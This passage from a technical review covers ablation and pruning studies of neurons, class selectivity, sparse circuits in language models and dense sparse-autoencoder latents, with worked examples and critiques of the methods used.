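Replacing the massive activations with their mean was harmless in all six models, but zeroing them had effects ranging from a 2 percent increase in perplexity to total collapse. So even an enormous, nearly constant value is not always needed. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Zeroing tended to do more damage in models where the massive activations rose quickly in the first layers, stayed almost constant and fell quickly at the end, but there were exceptions.

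### Pruning by the share of zeros

The share of inputs for which a ReLU neuron outputs zero is one minus its firing rate. In *Network Trimming* (2016), Hu and colleagues proposed pruning neurons for which this share is high. Pruning is safest for neurons with little or no activity. Sokar and colleagues, for example, pruned dormant neurons without affecting their agent's performance.

For neurons that are sometimes active, the share of zeros doesn't measure how large the output is or how much it affects the next layer. Suppose one neuron outputs 5 on 2 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, while another outputs 0.1 on every input, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Zeroing the first changes the next layer by an average squared amount of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the second. The rule would remove the first neuron first because 98 percent of its outputs are zero, even though its effect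 is 50 times larger.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage caused by removing rarely active neurons. In a network with 100 equally common classes, a neuron that is active only on one class outputs zero on 99 percent of inputs. If removing it made the network fail on that entire class, overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. Researchers who remove such neurons should therefore check accuracy for each class.

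Without correction, pruning tends to exaggerate the importance of often-active neurons compared with rarely active ones, because it is a permanent zero ablation and also removes each neuron's average output. Researchers can correct for this by adding wμ to the bias of each receiving neuron, where μ is the pruned neuron's mean activation and w is the weight connecting it to the receiving neuron. This turns the pruning into mean ablation.

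Retraining after pruning complicates the result in the same way as Cetin and colleagues' activity penalty. The remaining neurons can learn to compensate for the pruned ones, so a network may recover its accuracy even if it relied on the pruned neurons before.

### How much activity language models can lose

Most recent language models have almost no exact zeros to count, so Szatkowski and colleagues used the top-p rule described earlier, which zeroes a layer's smallest outputs. They applied it to every feed-forward layer, tried a range of values for p, and measured average accuracy on nine tasks. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy.

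| Model | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |

These figures are for the neurons' final outputs in each feed-forward layer. The models tolerated less sparsity in the layer's inputs and other intermediate values. Keeping a fixed number of the largest outputs gave almost the same results as the top-p rule, so the exact selection rule probably matters little.

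Critical sparsity generally rises with model size, although the Qwen models do not follow the trend consistently. A larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons on each token but still need more neurons per layer. At critical sparsity, Gemma3-1B keeps about 3,440 of its 6,912 neurons per layer (50%), while Gemma3-27B keeps about 5,570 of 21,504 (26%).

This is good evidence that many non-zero outputs make little difference to performance. It doesn't show that a network could permanently lose the same share of neurons, because the rule selects neurons again for every token. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that produces text by refining a whole sequence over many steps, the set of retained neurons changed substantially between the first step and later ones.

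The rule also doesn't select neurons for the information they carry. At p = 0.7, it would keep neuron A in the earlier cat-and-dog table on all four pictures, because A's constant output of 2 is large. It would zero neuron B on both dogs, where B outputs only 0.4 and 0.5. But B would still separate cats from dogs just as well, because it would output about 3 for cats and 0 for dogs. Setting a small output to zero is often closer to rounding than to removing the neuron, which helps explain why models still work well with so many outputs set to zero.

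The 99 percent criterion can also understate loss. On a task with two possible answers, guessing scores 50 percent. If a model's accuracy falls from 70 to 69.3 percent, it keeps 99 percent of its accuracy but loses 3.5 percent of its advantage over guessing. Tolerance of sparsity also varies by task. For LLaDA-8B, critical sparsity was 51 percent on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 83 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

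Szatkowski and colleagues also found that effective rank, as a share of layer width, fell with model size in the Gemma and Llama models, which they interpret as greater redundancy in larger models. Their calculation doesn't subtract the average outputs first, so a large constant component could account for part of the low rank. Effective rank also predicted poorly how much sparsity different activations within a layer could tolerate. The gate values, which come from an earlier stage of each neuron's computation, had about the same effective rank as the final outputs but tolerated less sparsity.

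### Small circuits for particular tasks

Another approach is to search for the neurons that a network needs for one task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and mean-ablated all the others. They then calculated

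faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where m is the average score difference with only the circuit intact, with no neurons intact, or with all of them intact. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. Applying the same formula after ablating the circuit itself gives a measure they call completeness, which should be close to 0.

About 200 neurons, less than 0.05 percent of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. When the researchers used the outputs of each feed-forward layer instead of the neurons inside it, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger.

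The other neurons were held at their average outputs rather than switched off. The result therefore shows that the model can produce the right verb form when those outputs don't vary, but it may still depend on their averages. If the averages come from sentences with the same structure, they preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit then has to supply only what differs between the sentences, which is whether the subject is singular or plural.

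Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for other tasks, including questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Twelve neurons appeared in every dataset and at many positions in the text. The researchers excluded them because they were always active and so did not seem to provide useful information about a particular task.

The scoring method may explain why these neurons kept appearing. The researchers use two versions of the score:

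with a comparison input: (h − h′) × g

without one: h × g

Here h is the neuron's output, h′ is its output on an input that differs only in the property of interest, and g estimates how much the result changes when the output changes slightly. For a neuron that outputs 10 on both inputs, the first score is 0 and the second is 10g. The circuits for the capital-city questions used the second version, which counts a constant output as a contribution, much as zero ablation does. Excluding the twelve neurons therefore seems reasonable, but being always active doesn't by itself show that they were uninformative, since the size of their output can still vary. Mean ablation would have been a better test.

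Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked whether circuits like these are consistent across examples and specific to their tasks. They studied five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of neurons. They defined the task's circuit as the neurons selected in at least half of the examples. They repeated the analysis with larger units: attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. The table gives results for two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

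| Measure | Neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) | Larger units (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit | 3.9% / 4.5% | 88.6% / 78.4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 29.4 / 26.8 points | 0.7 / 5.4 points |

The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but included only a small share of the neurons selected for each example. Measured as a percentage of the original accuracy, the drop from removing these circuits was about 51 points larger than the drop from removing the same number of random neurons. This is strong evidence that a minority of neurons matters far more for a given task than the rest. Li and Subramani set the removed neurons' activations to zero, and they reached the same conclusions when they replaced the activations with their means instead, so a loss of constant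 offsets is unlikely to explain the result.

The low consistency is harder to interpret. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000, whereas subject–verb agreement required only about 200. If the other tasks also depend on a few hundred neurons, most of the selected neurons would be unnecessary and could change from example to example without affecting the answer. The researchers also found low consistency with smaller selections, but even the smallest, 1 percent, contains more than 2,000 neurons.

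The scoring method also had a large effect. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP neuron circuits shared only 16 percent of the neurons that appeared in either one. A neuron's membership in a circuit is therefore much weaker evidence of its importance than the result of ablating the whole group.

### Why single removals can mislead

A neuron may look unimportant when it is removed alone because other neurons carry the same signal. Suppose two neurons both output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the network answers "cat" if their sum exceeds 0.5 and "dog" otherwise. Zeroing either neuron alone leaves every answer correct, but zeroing both makes every answer "dog".

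With more copies, even fairly large removals can look harmless. If 100 copies each contribute 0.01 to the sum, a researcher can remove 49 of them and the network will still classify every picture correctly. Removing one more lowers the sum for cats to 0.5, and the network then misses every cat. Researchers therefore need to remove groups of increasing size and compare the effect of each with that of removing random groups of the same size.

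Removing neurons one at a time can also exaggerate their importance. Suppose two neurons always output 10, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Zeroing one neuron changes the result by 10, even though zeroing both changes nothing. Mean ablation avoids this error because it replaces each neuron's output with its average, which is still 10.

Widening a network can add redundancy without changing its function. If we copy every neuron in a layer and halve all the outgoing weights, the network computes the same outputs at the same activation density. But zeroing one neuron now has half as much effect on the next layer as before. A wide layer can therefore tolerate losing any single neuron even if every signal it carries is important.

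A neuron may also be safe to remove because the network barely uses it, for example if its outgoing weights are close to zero. Removing it alone gives the same result as removing one of several copies. To tell these cases apart, researchers can find other neurons whose outputs predict its output and ablate the whole set. Performance should fall if the neurons are copies of a useful signal.

Redundancy may explain one of Li and Subramani's exceptions. On a task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, ablating the neuron circuit selected for that task left accuracy unchanged. Other neurons may have carried the same information, or the scoring methods may have selected the wrong neurons. Mean-ablating every neuron outside the circuit would help decide between these explanations. If the model still answered correctly, the circuit would contain enough information for the task, and redundancy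 would be the likelier explanation.

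## Do neurons that discriminate matter more than neurons that merely respond?

If a network relies on the information its neurons carry, removing the neurons that discriminate best should do the most damage. Researchers have tested this mainly in image classifiers, usually with the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's mean output for its preferred class with its mean output for the others. (A unit is a neuron in a dense layer or a channel in a convolutional one.) Their results conflict, partly because they measured damage differently and compared different sets of units.

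### Selectivity and overall performance

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in three image classifiers: a network with two dense hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network and a 50-layer residual network. They compared each unit's class selectivity index with the resulting increase in test loss. In the dense network, which classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, where 1 would mean that removing a more selective neuron always did more damage. Many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In the convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the less selective channels tended to matter more.

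Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information with the class was generally a poor predictor too. Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor guide to importance and suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

They replaced activations with zero because mean ablation did more damage than zeroing in the CIFAR-10 networks. This is surprising, since mean ablation causes a smaller average squared change in the next layer. It may be because accuracy also depends on how many images a replacement disturbs. If a unit outputs 10 on 5 percent of images and 0 on the rest, zeroing it changes its output only on that 5 percent. Mean ablation sets it to its average, 0.5, on every image, and these small errors can add up when researchers replace many units at once.

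### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy misses most of the damage from removing a unit. One channel in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Those two losses lower the average over all 365 classes by only 0.1 points.

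Removing other channels had similar effects. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing channels that were more selective did less damage to overall accuracy but caused a larger drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class. Both results make sense if selective channels are specialised, because a specialised channel can be vital to one class and irrelevant to hundreds of others.

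The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will exceed zero by chance alone, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which are weighted combinations of all the channels in a layer. Removing single channels caused larger drops in the worst-affected class than removing random directions did, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

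They also trained a classifier to use a channel's selectivity for every class to predict which class removing the channel would harm most. The classifier was trained on three copies of AlexNet with different starting weights and was right for 38 percent of channels in two other copies. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but it was wrong for most channels, so a channel's selectivity is only a partial guide to which class depends on it.

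### Comparing neurons within a layer

These were convolutional channels. Amjad, Liu and Geiger studied fully connected networks in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), and later revised the paper to discuss Zhou and colleagues' results. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they averaged results over at least 35 networks with different starting weights.

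In the ReLU networks, they reduced each neuron's output to its on/off state and calculated three scores:

- **Entropy**, H(p), which depends only on the neuron's firing rate p.
- **Mutual information** between the on/off state and the class.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity**, which measures how much the neuron's behaviour on one class differs from its behaviour overall.

The formula for KL selectivity is

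KL selectivity = max over classes y of Σ P(t|y) log₂(P(t|y) / P(t))

where t is the neuron's state, on or off. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is active only on one class scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A neuron that is active on the other nine classes and silent on that one gets the same score, even though its firing rate is 90 percent. If it always outputs 1 when active, its class selectivity index is only 0.06. KL selectivity is therefore fairer to highly active neurons that discriminate by switching off.

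Amjad and colleagues removed progressively larger groups of neurons, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring ones, because removing one neuron from a redundant network often has no visible effect. When they ranked all the neurons in an MNIST network together, their results resembled those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the neurons with the least mutual information did more damage than removing random ones, especially in networks trained with dropout.

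They attribute this to differences between layers. Neurons in the second hidden layer carry more information individually, but they are also more redundant. Neurons in the first layer carry less information individually, but the second layer needs them to compute anything. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons therefore destroys most of the first layer. An invented example shows how this can reverse a correlation:

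| Layer | Information carried by each of three neurons | Damage from removing each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 bits | 4, 5, 6 |
| Second | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 bits | 1, 2, 3 |

The rank correlation between information and damage is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

The scores became useful when Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons separately within each layer. In the first hidden layer of the Fashion-MNIST networks, removing low-scoring neurons did less damage than removing random ones, and removing high-scoring neurons did more. This was true of all three scores, but entropy gave the smallest difference. Since entropy depends only on the firing rate, this is direct evidence from a dense layer that discrimination predicts importance better than firing rate does. But it doesn't test the effect of high activity itself, because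 entropy is the same for firing rates of 10 and 90 percent.

In the second layer, however, removing neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than removing random ones. This could happen if one class is much easier to recognise than the rest, because KL selectivity might then rank most neurons by how well they identify that class and give low scores to neurons needed to recognise the others. The relationship between scores and damage was also weak in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation.

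Dead neurons probably explain part of the success on CIFAR-10. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons had scores above zero. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Amjad and colleagues think many of the others were inactive. If so, checking which neurons ever respond would have identified them just as well.

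Class selectivity is also a questionable measure of discrimination in the early layers of an image network. A channel that detects vertical edges may respond to every class, so its selectivity index can be near zero even if it separates vertical edges from horizontal ones perfectly. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Ukita, who found that removing orientation-selective filters from early layers did more harm than removing unselective ones. The negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found in early layers is therefore weak evidence against the importance of discrimination in general.

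### Broadly responding units in dense layers

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, tested single removals in fc6 and fc7, two dense layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons each, in both AlexNet and VGG-19. They used five images from each of 1,000 categories, choosing the images the networks recognised best. They measured selectivity with an index like the one above, and also with

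sparseness = (1 − (Σ r_k)² / (N Σ r_k²)) / (1 − 1/N)

where r_k is the neuron's output on image k and N is the number of images. Sparseness is 1 if the neuron responds to a single image and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. For a neuron that outputs either 0 or one fixed value, sparseness is almost exactly one minus the firing rate.

The table gives the correlation of each measure with the increase in loss after removal.

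| Layer | Selectivity index | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Neurons that responded more broadly therefore mattered more, clearly in fc6 and only slightly in fc7. This looks like evidence that responsiveness matters, and Simpson's paradox between layers can't explain it because the comparison is within a single dense layer. Removing some selective neurons even lowered the loss. But the effects were tiny. In one example, removing a selective neuron lowered the loss by 0.05 percent, while removing a less selective one raised it by 0.29 percent.

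The less selective neuron in that example had an index of 0.71, so its mean output for its preferred category was about six times its mean output for the others. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that "relatively non-selective" might be a better term. They compared moderately selective neurons with extremely selective ones, so their results provide little evidence about neurons that respond equally to everything.

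They also looked at 597 neurons in AlexNet's fc6 that had above-median selectivity and whose removal lowered the overall loss. Removing one of these neurons usually raised the loss for its own category and lowered it for the others. The improvement for the other categories partly results from how they chose the neurons, since the overall loss can fall only if it falls in some categories. The increase for the neuron's own category is more informative, and it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that selective units serve particular classes.

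Kanda and colleagues reduced a layer to 1,000 neurons and varied the share with below-median selectivity. Accuracy was highest with a mixture of more and less selective neurons, and lower when all 1,000 came from either half. When neurons were removed one at a time, some selective ones had looked useless or harmful, but a layer with no neurons from the more selective half performed worse than a mixed one.

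### How broad responses can be useful

A neuron that responds to many classes can carry more information than one that responds to a single class. For example, three neurons can encode eight equally common classes if each neuron is active on four of them and every class has a different combination of active neurons. Eight neurons can also encode these classes if each is active on a different one. In both codes, active neurons always output 1.

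| | Three broad neurons | Eight narrow neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation density | 50% | 12.5% |
| Class selectivity index of each neuron | 0.4 | 1 |
| Information about the class in each neuron | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Accuracy after zeroing one neuron | 50% | At least 87.5% |

Zeroing a broad neuron makes four classes look exactly like the other four, so the network misclassifies half the images. Zeroing a narrow neuron affects only one class. Removing the less selective neurons does more damage because they discriminate between more classes, so this pattern is not evidence that responsiveness alone is useful.

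A neuron that carries no information about the class on its own can still be necessary. For example, one neuron's output might equal the brightness of a picture, and another's might equal the brightness plus 1 if the picture shows a cat. If cats and dogs have the same wide range of brightness, the first neuron can't separate them, and the second does so poorly. Testing each neuron separately would miss the value of the brightness neuron. A linear probe on both could subtract the first output from the second, which gives 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog, and so classify every picture correctly.

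These examples show how Kanda and colleagues' broader neurons could have been useful. But zero ablation tends to exaggerate the importance of highly active neurons, so it could produce the same correlations even if the broader neurons carried no more information than the others. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Selectivity and activity together

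*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) compares activity, selectivity and ablation damage in small image classifiers with two dense layers of 512 neurons each. Meyes and colleagues placed neurons with similar responses close together on a two-dimensional map, then coloured the map by each measure. The neurons most selective for a class were often not the ones that responded most strongly to it, and neither pattern matched the map of ablation damage. They conclude that no single measure is enough to identify important neurons. The evidence is mostly visual, and each activity map shows responses to only one picture.

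Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested the combination of selectivity and activity more systematically. They used four image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each unit they measured the mean output on a target class, μ_target, and on a sample of other classes, μ_other. They plotted the two means against each other and rotated the axes, which gives, apart from a constant scale,

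selectivity = μ_target − μ_other

magnitude = (μ_target + μ_other) / 2

Selectivity here is a plain difference, so it grows with the size of a unit's output, unlike the class selectivity index. The table gives both values for four invented units.

| Mean on target class | Mean on other classes | Selectivity | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

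For each layer and target class, Hayne and colleagues then followed these steps:

1. Divide the units into four equal strips by selectivity.
2. Divide each strip into four equal groups by magnitude. This gives a 4 × 4 grid of 16 groups, each with 256 neurons in a dense layer of 4,096.
3. Train a linear probe on the activations of each group and record its accuracy.
4. Zero all the units in one group and run the network on images of the target class.
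5. Record how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all classes. If it falls from 3rd to 40th, the rank deficit for that image is 37.
6. Average the rank deficits over the images of the target class.

They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet, with 2,500 images, and for eight classes in each of the other networks.

In all four networks, removing the group of neurons that was both most selective for the target class and most active did the most damage on average. In AlexNet and VGG16, removing any other group seldom had much effect. Removing neighbouring groups typically did far less damage, so importance did not rise gradually with selectivity and activity. The size and location of the effect varied by class. For bookcases, the largest rank deficit was almost 300 and came from AlexNet's third convolutional layer. For the junco, a small bird, the deficits never exceeded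 60, and the largest came from the second dense layer.

The probes, by contrast, were most accurate on groups of units at both ends of the selectivity scale, those that responded much more to the target class and those that responded much more to other classes. Removing units that responded more to other classes did not affect the network's ability to identify the target class. Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes find important units only to the extent that the most decodable units are also the ones the network needs.

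Part of this mismatch comes from how they measured damage. The last unit in the table is informative because it outputs 0 on images of the target class, so any nonzero output rules that class out. But zeroing the unit changes nothing on images of the target class, which are the only ones that count towards the rank deficit. Removing it could still cause the network to mistake other images for the target class, and a fair comparison with the probe would have to count those errors too.

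The joint effect of selectivity and activity may have another explanation. Units high on both measures have a large mean output on the target class, so zeroing them removes a lot of output from the images being tested. In the table, zeroing the most selective unit removes 10, while zeroing the unit that responds equally to all classes removes 9. If only the amount of output mattered, zeroing highly active but unselective groups should do almost as much damage. In AlexNet and VGG16 it generally did not, which suggests that selectivity mattered too. In MobileNetV2, groups with high magnitude were consistently important, so the loss of constant outputs could explain more of the damage there.

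The finding may also explain why Morcos and colleagues saw so little effect of selectivity. Ranking units by selectivity alone groups highly active units with barely active ones, which averages strong effects with weak ones.

This result may not apply directly to activation density, because magnitude is a unit's average output, not how often it fires. A unit that outputs 10 on one image in ten has the same magnitude as one that outputs 1 on every image. The grid also compares different levels of activity among units of similar selectivity, but it doesn't match units for activity and then vary their selectivity. Hayne and colleagues tested only selectivity for classes, chose the size of the grid by hand, and used zero ablation throughout. Three of the networks had only eight classes, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

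Evidence from language networks is more mixed. Amjad and colleagues describe work by Dalvi and colleagues (2019), who ranked neurons in recurrent language networks by the weight a linear classifier gave them. Removing the highest-ranked neurons harmed word tagging more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. But Hayne and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest in which removing a neuron highly selective for sentiment had a negligible effect. Li and Subramani chose which transformer neurons to ablate by their estimated effect on the model's answer, not by how well they discriminated, so their results leave the question open.

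### Training networks to be more or less selective

All these experiments removed units from networks that had learned to work with them. They can't show whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because a network trained without them might have found another solution. Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

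loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

During training, Leavitt and Morcos calculated the class selectivity index of every unit outside the output layer, then averaged it within each layer and across layers. They included this average in the loss, weighted by α, so that a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. Training is normal when α = 0. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting.

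The table shows what happened when they reduced selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and data | Mean selectivity after normal training | Selectivity reduced by a factor of | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 3 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 2.5 | None |
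| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 20 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 10 | About −1 point |

Penalizing class selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent at the best setting. Even the smallest reward for selectivity that was tested lowered accuracy significantly in all three networks, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent. These networks clearly did not need as much class selectivity as normal training gave them.

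A network might satisfy the penalty without changing its representation much. For example, it could spread a class signal over many units, so that each has a low selectivity index but a weighted sum of them is still selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest selectivity. The maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than hide selectivity in combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at all penalty strengths.

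That exception matters for dense layers, which usually come near the end of an image classifier. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the last three layers, ResNet18's accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point at best, and ResNet20's fell. Most of the benefit in ResNet18 therefore seems to come from earlier layers, where units detect edges or textures that are rarely specific to one class.

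A unit with a low class selectivity index can still discriminate well, as the three broad neurons in the eight-class example showed. Reducing selectivity in the ResNet18 networks improved their image classification, so their units together must still have discriminated well. The experiment shows that units do not need a strong preference for one class, but it does not show that discrimination is unnecessary.

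A unit can get a high selectivity index by staying silent on almost every image, so Leavitt and Morcos checked how often the channels responded. In ResNet18, nearly all of them responded to almost every image across the range of α, even though accuracy varied from about 25 to 54 percent. In ResNet20, most channels still responded to over 80 percent of images at α = 0.7, where accuracy had fallen by 5 points. A channel covers many positions in an image and counts as active if it responds at any of them, so it reaches a high firing rate more easily than a neuron in a dense layer. Even so, firing rates in ResNet18 would not have distinguished the best networks from those that had lost half their accuracy.

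## Are frequently active features in language models meaningful?

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for clearer units by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the model's activations. Ideally, each unit (latent) is active on few tokens and has one recognisable meaning. But some latents are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, and their meaning is hard to tell from the text that activates them. Like neurons with high firing rates, these dense latents may carry information that the model uses, or they may only be responsive.

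Some dense latents clearly have a function. In the most detailed study so far, however, researchers could explain fewer than half of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A token's hidden state, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, is also called the residual stream. An SAE turns this vector, x, into a list of latent activations, f, and then back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

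x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. The function σ sets most values to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps each value that is above its latent's learned threshold. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation.

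Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while limiting L0, the average number of latents active on a token. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has numbers. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 numbers per token, and a typical SAE for it has 16,384 latents.

### What carries over to dense layers

A dense latent is part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained separately from the language model, so it is different from a neuron in a dense layer. Its density measures how often it is active, not how many neurons are active in any layer of the model. Training a new SAE for the same model can produce different latents, even though the model's neurons haven't changed.

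Frequent activity is also stronger evidence of usefulness in an SAE than in an ordinary dense layer. SAE training limits activity, so a latent that is active on 40 percent of tokens must usually improve the reconstruction enough to justify being active that often. Most dense layers have no such limit. But SAE training rewards reconstructing all of x, so a latent can improve the reconstruction by representing information that the language model's later layers don't use.

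The percentages in this research therefore don't apply to dense layers, but the need for separate evidence of information and use does.

### Removing the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artefact of SAE training. They worked with layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, close to the model's output, and used the usual 10 percent cut-off for dense latents. The experiment had three steps:

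1. Train a TopK SAE on the layer's activations and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Set the part of each activation that lies in this subspace to zero, and train a new SAE on what remains.
3. As a control, do the same with the subspace of an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The SAE from step 2 learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. This held for SAEs with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not remove them.

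If SAE training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in step 2, so the experiment is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the model's activations. The control matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variation, and dense latents may account for much more variation than others. A stricter control would remove other directions that account for as much variation as the dense latents.

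Even with a perfect control, the result would not show that the signal is useful. If a model's activations contained random noise along one direction on every token, an SAE might learn dense latents for that noise. Those latents would disappear if we removed the direction, even though the noise would be useless to the model.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that when SAEs were trained from different random weights, the subspace of the dense latents stayed much the same, but the individual latents did not. This supports treating the subspace as a property of the language model, but is a reason for caution about interpreting each latent individually.

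### Pairs of opposite latents

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score,

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

where e and d are the latents' encoder and decoder directions, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions. If the two similarities are −0.96 and −0.97, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

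Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, in another layer of Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

The likely reason is that these latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, like the pair of ReLU neurons that passed on a number between −1 and 1. If the quantity is present on every token and positive about half the time, each latent can be active on nearly half of all tokens, and a count of dense latents then includes the same signal twice.

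*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes an SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. This can change which signals count as dense. Two opposite latents that are each active on 8 percent of tokens would both fall below the usual cut-off, but a single latent that replaced them would be active on 16 percent and count as dense.

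### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues analysed existing JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B to find out what dense latents represent. They identified six classes of these latents.

| Class | What the latents represent | Test for membership | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10. Text: all layers |
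| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Over 75% of changes after steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in them | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first character | Dense only in the last layer |
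| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | All parts of the model |

To test whether latents track position, Sun and colleagues used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and compared the activation along each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Latents that tracked paragraphs still did so when the text contained artificial line breaks, which suggests that they follow real paragraph boundaries. A model could use this information to predict when a sentence will end. But the test shows only a correlation, and a correlation of 0.4 means that position accounts for just 16 percent of the variance in the ranks.

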